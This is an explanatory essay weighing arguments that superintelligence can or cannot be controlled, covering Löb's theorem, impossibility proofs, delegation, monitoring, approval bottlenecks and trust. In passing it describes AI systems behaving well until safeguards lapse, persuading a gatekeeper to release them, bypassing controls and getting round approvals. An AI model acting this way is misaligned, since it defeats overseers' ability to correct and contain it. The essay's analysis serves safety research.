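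Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a method that a computer can run, at least in principle. It gives probabilities to unsettled mathematical claims and treats these probabilities as market prices, set so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that such a system comes to trust its future self. If it supposes that it will give a claim a probability above 90% after thinking longer, it gives the claim at least about 90% on that supposition. This is close to the kind of deference that Dorst and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require the system to know which claims it will later accept.

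This guarantee holds only in the long run. Demski and colleagues note that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, and the method is far too slow for practical use. The guarantee also justifies trust only in more of the same reasoning, not in a machine with a different design or goals.

Demski and colleagues try to extend such trust from beliefs to decisions. They say that one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the opportunity. By this standard, an agent can fail to trust itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it makes each choice separately and is more than two-thirds sure that its other choice is red, pressing red has the higher expected value. But it would do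 better if it could modify itself to press green every time.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which an agent that makes its choices separately never strictly prefers to modify itself. The agent has to know only that it will later do whatever its decision rule recommends, not what that will be. This fits Vinge's principle, but the other conditions are strong. A modification may change the agent's response to only one situation, and there must be no coordination problems like the one with the buttons. The agent must also value its future choice at least as highly as it would if it knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it almost a violation of Vinge's principle.

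### Does the obstacle affect trained systems?

The obstacle from Löb's theorem applies to people or machines that require a proof of reliability. It doesn't apply directly to any current AI system, because language models don't act on proofs in a fixed theory. The theorem doesn't prevent a model or its developers from correctly judging that the model's successor is reliable.

The main reason to insist on a proof is that small risks accumulate over many rewrites. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a system's goals, a million rewrites have a 63% chance of ruining them at least once. Soares and Fallenstein point out that people already use formal logic when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software. They accept that practical agents will have to reason under uncertainty, and treat purely logical reasoning as a starting point for research.

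Developers might avoid much of the problem by limiting what can change. In a comment on *Seeking Collaborators*, a reader favours research that assumes the top level of the learning algorithm stays fixed while the rest becomes very powerful. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a similar, practical design that keeps a base model frozen and lets the system modify only a small component and the software around the model. Each modification must pass a statistical test, and the tests share a fixed limit on the total risk of error. Under a 5% limit, for example, a designer could allow a 2.5% risk of wrongly accepting the first change and halve the allowed risk for each later change. The total would never exceed 5%, however many changes there were. However, the tests can only select among behaviours that the frozen model already produces. They also need evidence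 that resembles real use, which is hard to get from a system that can recognise a test.

A valid proof about a machine can still leave out something important. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a search program design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. A proof based on an ordinary circuit diagram would have left out the radio. To prove a trained system safe, engineers would need an accurate description of a huge network that nobody designed by hand, and an exact definition of "safe". Both seem harder to get than a way round Löb's theorem.

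### Accurate, trusted and human-level

The old controller couldn't prove that a system was trustworthy. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, ask what follows if people trust a system anyway. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know".
- A group of people trusts a system if they assume that it is accurate.
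- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

They prove that no system can have all three. Suppose that a system, A, judges whether programs always finish, and that A always gives some answer. Someone writes a program, G, like the one in the halting problem proof. G loops forever if A answers that G always finishes, and finishes otherwise. An accurate A can't give that answer, so G finishes. Anyone who trusts A can prove that G finishes, but A can never give that answer.

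Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning, to whether one point in a network can be reached from another, and, with some restrictions on A, to whether a program enters a harmful state. The problem remains under a time limit of T steps. Like Pérez-Acle's checkers, A needs nearly T steps to judge a contrary program, but someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program won't finish in time.

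The human has an advantage because they can assume that A is accurate. Without this assumption, the argument proves only that G finishes if A is accurate, and A might well be able to prove that too. If A also assumed its own accuracy, it would conclude that G finishes, give that answer, and be wrong. A is in much the same position as the old controller, which couldn't use the soundness of its own theory as a premise.

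Whether the human has solved the problem depends on whether her trust comes from proofs or from tests, although Panigrahy and Sharan say that this difference doesn't matter. If tests have made her 99% sure that A is accurate, she can be about 99% sure from the argument that G finishes, but she hasn't proved it. In this simple case, she could prove it by running G and watching it stop, without trusting A at all. But in the full version of the theorem, the program has infinitely many possible inputs, so she can't try them all and has to rely on her assumption.

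Treating trust as knowledge also makes a system's ability depend on its reputation. An accurate system that nobody had heard of might count as reasoning at human level, but according to the theorem, it would lose that status as soon as somebody began to trust it, even though the system hadn't changed.

### Are such problems too artificial to matter?

Nobody needs a program like G for any ordinary purpose. A system that answered "don't know" about G but solved every problem people cared about would be extremely useful. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that their result concerns the worst case and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. But they point out that the theorems of Gödel and Turing also concerned worst cases and still identified limits on what is possible. They add, more speculatively, that programs may well consult an AI about themselves once AI systems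 have general abilities.

That seems plausible. For example, a company's software might ask an AI reviewer whether its latest update is safe before installing it. The software would normally follow the reviewer's advice, whereas the theorem needs a program that defies it. Someone could write such a program to attack the reviewer, but the reviewer could safely refuse to approve it. Training a new version of the reviewer to recognise that program wouldn't remove the limit, because someone could write another program that defied the new version, though the reviewer could refuse that one too.

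People would fail the same standard. Suppose a program waits for Alice to predict whether it will finish, and then finishes unless she predicts that it will. If Alice is never wrong, she can't predict that it will finish, but her colleague Bob, who trusts her, can, so by this definition Alice isn't a human-level reasoner. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that people are better reasoners than machines. They distinguish their result from the argument of John Lucas and Roger Penrose, who used Gödel's theorem to claim that human minds can do things no machine can.

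The theorem also applies to systems whose answers aren't certain. Panigrahy and Sharan consider a system that answers "halts" with some probability p, and call it calibrated if each program's real chance of halting is within 0.25 of p whenever p is above zero. They construct a program that, like Legg's, estimates the system's probabilities and does the opposite. It almost certainly runs forever if p is above ½ and halts if p is below ½. Every value of p above zero is too far from the program's real chance of halting, so a calibrated system must always abstain, and the program then halts with a probability of at least 99%.

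However, this kind of calibration has to hold for every program. People usually call a weather forecaster calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she gives a 70% chance of rain, even if she is badly wrong on one day. A system calibrated in this ordinary sense could give a bad answer about the contrary program and still be right about as often as it claimed.

Löb's theorem has a similar limit. It prevents a machine from proving that its own theory proves only true statements, but it doesn't prevent anyone from becoming confident of this. Neither theorem rules out an overseer being 99.9% sure that a machine would serve her goals. In the earlier delegation example, that confidence would be enough to justify delegating if a bad outcome meant a loss of 100, but not if it meant a loss of 10,000.

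## Does it follow that superintelligence cannot be controlled?

An overseer who is 99.9% sure of a machine's goals might still want a way to limit the damage if she is wrong. Several writers argue that she couldn't have one if the machine were a superintelligence. Most of their arguments rely on conflict between people and the machine, its speed, or competition among the people building it, rather than on premise 1, that people can't predict such a machine.

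*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, found six instances, from four speakers, of the argument that the intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable. According to this argument, people can't resist the machine because it can model, predict and exploit them. A more common argument, with 14 instances from 12 speakers, is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would compete with people and displace them.

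Haider makes unpredictability central in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*. She defines complete control as full predictability of an AI's actions together with total adherence to safety requirements. By this definition, if nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's actions, nobody can have complete control of it. But this is stricter than the ordinary meaning of control, since a person can control a dog on a lead without predicting everything it does.

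### Is control ruled out by definition?

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, argues that there is no possible world in which people control a superintelligence. His ten steps come down to three:

1. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human.
2. Anyone who limits what a superintelligence can do must be at least as intelligent as it is.
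3. So a human who limited one would be at least as intelligent as it is, which contradicts step 1.

Rudnick accepts that step 2 is false of minds in general. For example, the fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is less intelligent than the ants it controls. It invades an ant's muscles and makes the ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body. Rudnick says step 2 is only about superintelligences, which may be different in kind, but he admits he doesn't know why they would be.

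Rudnick supports step 2 mainly with a comparison to chess. A person can't beat AlphaZero in a fair game, though she might if she had days for each move and it had only minutes, or if a stronger computer helped her. He then compares control to a game whose only rules are the laws of physics. But extra time and help from another computer break no law of physics, so the overseer may use both in this game. She may also start by removing most of her opponent's pieces. The comparison therefore seems to support the opposite conclusion, at least if she can act before the machine does.

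Rudnick also cites an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI trapped in a box and tried to persuade a gatekeeper to release him. The gatekeeper would get $10 for refusing. Yudkowsky won both games Rudnick describes. This is good evidence against relying on a guard who can be persuaded to let the AI out, but it provides little evidence about a box that the guard can't open.

A more serious objection to step 2 is that people could give a machine a goal before it becomes superintelligent. A machine that wants to be kind to people has a reason to keep that goal as it improves itself, because changing the goal would make it less likely to be kind. Similarly, Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill. A superintelligence might also agree to a limit that people asked for.

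Rudnick replies that neither would be "significant" control, which has to last as long as the machine does. The machine could withdraw its consent, or a cosmic ray could flip a bit in its memory and change its goal. But these examples show only that the limit might fail. He set out to prove that there is no possible world in which people control a superintelligence, and a world where the goal happens to last is surely possible. At most, he has shown that people can't guarantee control, which is also true of a lift, since a cosmic ray could affect its controller.

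### Must people choose between safety and control?

Yampolskiy tries to prove that none of his four grades of control, from literal obedience to full delegation, can provide both safety and control with complete certainty. To rule out literal obedience, he imagines giving a machine the order "Disobey!" Obeying that order means disobeying it, and vice versa, so there is at least one order the machine can't follow.

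This paradox doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence, because a child or a simple robot given the same order would be in the same position. The paradox shows that no agent can obey every possible order, but an overseer can keep a machine's effects within a chosen set of outcomes without giving it a contradictory order. If she did give one, she would want the machine to reply that the order makes no sense.

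Yudkowsky once proposed that a machine should act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster". Yampolskiy, who argues against full delegation, objects that these wiser people would be very different from us, so the machine would have to impose their values on us or replace us with people who shared them. He adds that an advisor with the same values as ours wouldn't be very useful.

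That last claim seems wrong. An accountant can help a client pay less tax because she knows the law better, not because she has better values, and a doctor can help a patient because he knows which illness the patient has. Yampolskiy's worry is reasonable if the machine is supposed to improve on people's values, but not if it is only supposed to know more about how to satisfy them.

Yampolskiy says less about the two middle grades, which he treats as trade-offs between safety and control. A commenter on *Limits to the controllability of AGI*, a forum post that makes the same argument, complains that the post discusses two extremes badly and dismisses everything between them. This complaint is fair, and Yampolskiy accepts that people might find a balance in which a system is very beneficial and poses only limited risk. He would reply that limited risk isn't good enough when human survival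 is at stake. But, as with delegation, how much risk is acceptable depends on the alternatives.

Yampolskiy also argues that a machine that obeys everyone will obey malicious people, while a machine that refuses malicious people has taken control away from its users. He treats humanity as a single overseer, but a bank still controls a vault that opens only for some people. Deciding who should control a superintelligence is hard, but it is a political problem that would remain even if people could predict everything the machine did.

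### Fast machines and slow overseers

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, gives a broader argument in *Control Inversion* (2025). He says that meaningful human control requires people to be able to understand what a system is doing, change its goals, set boundaries on its behaviour, override its decisions, and shut it down in an emergency. He gives three reasons why they couldn't do all this with a superintelligence.

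**Conflict.** Aguirre thinks control is inherently adversarial, and that people would lose to an opponent that was faster and better at strategy, whatever constraints it started with. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, however, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that a machine with different goals from ours would probably cooperate with people or avoid them. But agents often cooperate because each has something to offer or could hurt the other, and a superintelligence might soon need nothing from people and have little to fear from them. Even if it left people alone, they would be safe but would still not control it.

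**Speed and complexity.** Aguirre argues that control would be impossible or meaningless even if the machine wanted what people want. He imagines a chief executive of a rapidly growing company whose employees live through almost a year for every week she experiences. Even if they are loyal, they have to settle questions and move on before she can answer. In a 2025 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI*, he compares people controlling a superintelligence to "a fern controlling General Motors".

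This argument holds even if the employees are predictable and loyal. It fits the example of the logistic map, which an observer could hold steady only if she corrected it often enough. But the chief executive could tell her employees to stop work whenever they needed her approval. The company would lose much of the benefit of its speed, but she would keep control of the decisions she cared about most. She could also write rules that applied while she was away, like the research leader's agenda.

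Aguirre says in the interview that autonomy and control are almost opposites, because an autonomous system acts without human input and control requires such input. However, the input can come beforehand. A thermostat runs all night without further input, and the sleeping householder still controls the temperature. Her control depends on choosing the right thing to hold steady, which would be much harder with a superintelligence running a country.

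Aguirre's third reason is that companies and governments are racing each other and have economic reasons to delegate more and more to machines. A company that made its machine wait for approval would fall behind one that didn't. This is a strong reply to the suggestion that the chief executive could slow her company down. But it is a claim about how people are likely to behave, and they could change the rules they compete under, so it can't show that control is impossible.

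Aguirre thinks they have good reason to, because the winner wouldn't control its superintelligence for long. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly warns that an escaped superintelligence might rule the states that competed to build it. It adds that at most one country could win and that the race could encourage countries to automate decisions about nuclear weapons.

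Despite his title, Aguirre accepts that people might be able to control superintelligence if they used formally verified systems, built them with extreme care and made them more capable only gradually. He thinks this would require reversing current priorities almost completely. His five requirements are also stricter than they need to be for some purposes. An overseer might not need to understand the machine if her boundaries always held, but if they might fail, she would need to understand it well enough to know when to shut it down.

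### Side effects that nobody can track

Remmelt Ellen's argument in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* relies much more on unpredictability. Unusually, it applies to the machine as well as its overseers. He considers machinery that learns and can maintain and reproduce its own parts without people. Whoever wants to keep its effects safe has to detect them, model where they lead, compare the result with what people need, and correct any difference. Ellen argues that this must eventually fail:

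1. The machinery's parts affect the world in far more ways than any control system can detect and model.
2. Some of the effects that go uncorrected will happen to help those parts survive and multiply.
3. Parts with such effects will become more common, as in natural selection, whatever goals the machinery has.
4. Machines can tolerate a much wider range of temperatures and pressures than people can, so the conditions that suit them will eventually be deadly to people.

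If this is right, a superintelligence whose goal was to protect people would fail too. A reader suggested that a superintelligence could solve the problem itself. Ellen replied that it would still need to detect and correct its effects on a world more complex than itself.

The first step is true but may not matter. As with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a controller doesn't have to track every disturbance separately if one response works against many of them. For example, a machine keeping the air breathable could measure the oxygen and replace what was missing without knowing what had used it up. The third step also requires changes to build up faster than the machinery corrects them, but computers can copy a file billions of times and check each copy for errors.

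Ellen concludes that human extinction becomes certain given enough time, but that time could be very long. If the chance of extinction is one in a million each year, extinction is almost certain eventually, but the cumulative chance takes about 690,000 years to reach 50%. A commenter on *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable* also points out that machines needn't stay on Earth and might live in symbiosis with people. Ellen may still be right about particular dangers, such as pollution from factories that no longer need human workers, but he would have to show how quickly they would build up, which his general argument doesn't do.

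### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that an overseer needs to match a machine's intelligence. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. Modern people are far more powerful than their distant ancestors because of better technology rather than better brains. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want to limit the power that AI systems acquire, using familiar engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and restricted permissions. People can use these methods without being as clever as the machine.

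The obvious objection is that intelligence can be used to gain power, as people did by inventing technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to let a system make important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. That would expose a clumsy system, but perhaps not one that behaves well until it detects that the safeguards are gone.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tries to work out how much intelligence can achieve by itself. He models research as a search through hypotheses, a fraction r of which would lead to progress. With probability β, which represents its intelligence, an agent tests the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks one at random. Its chance of testing a productive hypothesis is therefore

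β + (1 − β)r

Suppose one agent has a β of 0.9, another has a β of 0.1, and each test takes the same time whoever chooses it. If half of the hypotheses are productive, their chances of choosing a productive one are 0.95 and 0.55, so the first agent makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. If one in ten is productive, it is 4.8 times as fast. However rare productive hypotheses are, the first agent can't be more than nine times as fast, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

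In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis took 902 units of time to finish in a physical setting, compared with 9.4 in a digital setting where each test was 100 times faster. Requiring approval for some steps also reduced the advantage of intelligence. In the digital setting, the more intelligent agent (β = 0.9) was 8.6 times as fast as the less intelligent one (β = 0.1) without approvals, but only 2.8 times as fast with them. The more intelligent agent wastes little time on bad hypotheses, so waiting for approval takes up a larger share of its time.

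Luuk concludes that people should concentrate on restricting what AI systems can do and which secrets they can learn. This seems sensible, but his model doesn't show that greater intelligence can give at most a ninefold advantage. That limit comes from his choice of 0.9 and 0.1 as the two agents' values of β. If the weaker agent had a β of 0.0009, the limit would be a thousandfold, though the largest advantage in his simulations was about 82-fold. Both agents also choose from the same kinds of hypotheses and use the same tests. A superintelligence might think of hypotheses that no human would, invent a faster test, or find the answer in data that people already have.

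Approvals also slow a machine down only if it can't get round them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face got round theirs. Luuk acknowledges that his physical bottleneck is much weaker for purely digital activities, such as hacking. He recommends making important systems depend on a slow physical step, which he calls putting "physics in the loop". For example, a power station could require an engineer to turn a key before its safety limits can change, so a machine that had taken over every computer in the building would still have to persuade the engineer.

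### Does access make control easy?

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue that people can control AI systems in ways they have never been able to control each other. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network. They decide what it learns from, and can copy it, reset it, and test it in thousands of invented situations. Parents can do none of this to a child, and most children still grow up reasonably cooperative. Belrose and Pope conclude that controlling AI should be easier than controlling people.

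These advantages don't depend on being smarter than the machine. But access to a machine's strategy, which the human has in Ismail's centipede game, helps only someone who can use what she reads. A developer who can see a trillion numbers inside a network may have no idea what they mean. Training is limited too, because it changes a network according to how it behaves in training. It may not distinguish a system that shares its developers' goals from one that only behaves as if it does.

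A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on AI is easy to control*, a reply to Belrose and Pope, claims that people can have no direct insight into the mental processes of any being more intelligent than themselves. That is too strong, because Schut and colleagues found ideas inside AlphaZero that were new to human chess and taught some of them to grandmasters. The commenter also thinks that people who believe a superintelligence can be aligned should have to prove it, instead of asking others to prove that it is dangerous. This seems reasonable for anyone who proposes to build one, since they would be exposing everyone else to the risk.

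So access probably makes an AI easier to control than an equally capable person. Whether it is enough to control a superintelligence depends on whether people's ability to interpret such systems improves as quickly as the systems do.

### Building something other than an agent

Most of these arguments are about agents. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and colleagues proposed instead building a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It would account for uncertainty by weighing the answers derived from every theory that fits the data.

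Such a system could also act as a check on agents. Suppose an agent proposes releasing a new microbe to clean up an oil spill. The predictor assigns a 70% probability to a theory in which the microbe is harmless, 20% to one in which it has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and 10% to one in which it has a 50% chance. The total chance of serious harm is 0.002 + 0.05, or 5.2%. If the limit is 1%, the predictor blocks the release, even though it rates the microbe as probably harmless.

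This design is mathematically appealing because more computing power should bring the predictor's answers closer to the ideal probabilities given its data and starting assumptions. The predictor should therefore become more reliable as it becomes more capable, whereas an agent with a mistaken goal usually becomes more dangerous. For this to work, the predictor's candidate theories must include one close to the truth, training must produce the intended probabilities, and the system must not develop goals of its own. Someone also has to define "harm" clearly enough for the predictor to estimate its probability.

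A system that only makes predictions can still affect the world. If customers hear its forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A system rewarded for accuracy might learn to choose self-fulfilling forecasts. Its builders would have to train it to describe the world without favouring answers for their effects. Users could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what a capable agent would do next and then doing it.

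Aguirre favours a different restriction, which is to build systems with only the qualities that a job needs. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) describes artificial general intelligence as a combination of high capability, generality and autonomy, and points out that current systems usually lack at least one of these. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well but is narrow. A self-driving car needs autonomy but no knowledge of virology. In his interview, he complains that anyone who wants a personal assistant to manage a calendar now gets one that also knows nuclear physics and virology.

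People could also limit a powerful system to producing work they can check, such as formal proofs in Lean, but this wouldn't help with questions like how to govern a country.

In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith treats such restrictions as legitimate ways to get the benefits of superintelligence without building superintelligent agents. He also thinks people should be willing to give up some of the benefits for safety. The main objection is that competition pushes companies toward general, autonomous systems, which can replace more human work. Aguirre agrees that without regulation, market forces won't prevent this. If the restrictions would work, though, people don't have to choose between controlling a superintelligent agent and giving up advanced AI.

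### Trust in place of control

If people do build a superintelligent agent, it might look after them even if they couldn't control it. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, said in 2025 that the only good example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested giving machines something like maternal instincts.

Yampolskiy and Aguirre had already used the same comparison, but they draw a different conclusion. Both accept that parents usually want what is good for their children, but deny that the children are in control. Yampolskiy thinks people would have to choose between being cared for like babies and remaining free. Aguirre doesn't expect people to control a superintelligence, so he says they will probably need it to share their goals if they are to survive.

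Part of this disagreement is about what "control" means. A crying baby can reliably get fed, so it does control something, but the mother decides whether it goes to the doctor. The more important problem is that nobody knows how to produce a mother's concern in a machine, or how to tell it from a good imitation. Evolution produced that concern over millions of years, and the babies of mothers who lacked it often died. Children also grow up and take over their own affairs, whereas people might depend on the machine forever.

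Conitzer's *Ant aligned humans* illustrates a further difficulty by imagining people who serve ants by doing what the ants would want, according to the ants' own concepts. In one version, a disease spreads through the colony, and the people could have stopped it if they had spent some time learning about the world. The ants would never have asked them to do so, because ants have no concept of medical research. People who used their own judgment would do more for the ants' health, but the ants would have less say in what happened to them. A superintelligence that served people would also have to choose between using its own judgment and doing what people would want by their own concepts.

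Mazzu (2024), in *Supertrust*, argues that trying to control a superintelligence permanently makes people less safe. In his view, the attempt builds distrust into the machine, and a superintelligence that can't trust people can't be relied on to obey controls it could probably bypass. He wants developers to aim for mutual trust instead.

Mazzu is right that if a machine can bypass its controls, they work only as long as it chooses to respect them. But it isn't clear that a machine would resent supervision as a person might, and many trustworthy people don't resent it. Airline pilots accept medical examinations and cockpit recorders because they know passengers can't read their minds. Giving up such checks would also be most dangerous with a machine whose goals were bad, and an overseer couldn't rule out bad goals in advance. As in the delegation example, partial control reduces how much she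 has to trust the machine, so she has good reason to keep both control and trust.

Even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could be dangerous. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would give people, including the power to create dangerous technologies more easily. An obedient superintelligence that helped a terrorist might be worse for everyone else than a disobedient one that refused. Nielsen also worries that work on making AI do what its users want speeds up progress towards these dangerous capabilities.

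### Would more time help?

Some researchers want to slow the development of superintelligence. Axios' *First look* (July 2026) reported on a plan by six authors, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Thomas Larsen. Kokotajlo told Axios that delaying superintelligence would give society more time to prepare and solve the problems it creates. Larsen said they wanted its development to take "many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of a single year.

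Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, write that under the plan the United States and China would agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI systems rapidly design better ones, and each could verify that the other was complying. Superintelligence would then arrive in 2040, after a decade of work on alignment and on keeping the changes reversible. Even with this delay, only 8% of Americans would have paid work by the mid-2030s.

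A slower pace would weaken some of the arguments for uncontrollability more than others. It would reduce competitive pressure as long as both countries kept the agreement. It would also give overseers more time to test each system before its successor arrived, though it wouldn't make them think any faster once a superintelligence was running. It wouldn't affect Rudnick's argument, which is supposed to hold however long people take.

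The value of a delay therefore depends on whether control is impossible or just very difficult. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky, who is often considered a pessimist, as saying that he would feel very relaxed about people's chances if they had 200 years to work on the problem and "no penalty for failing at it". An agreement between governments couldn't remove the penalty for failing with a superintelligence, but it could give people time to make more of their mistakes with weaker systems and to learn from each system before building the next.
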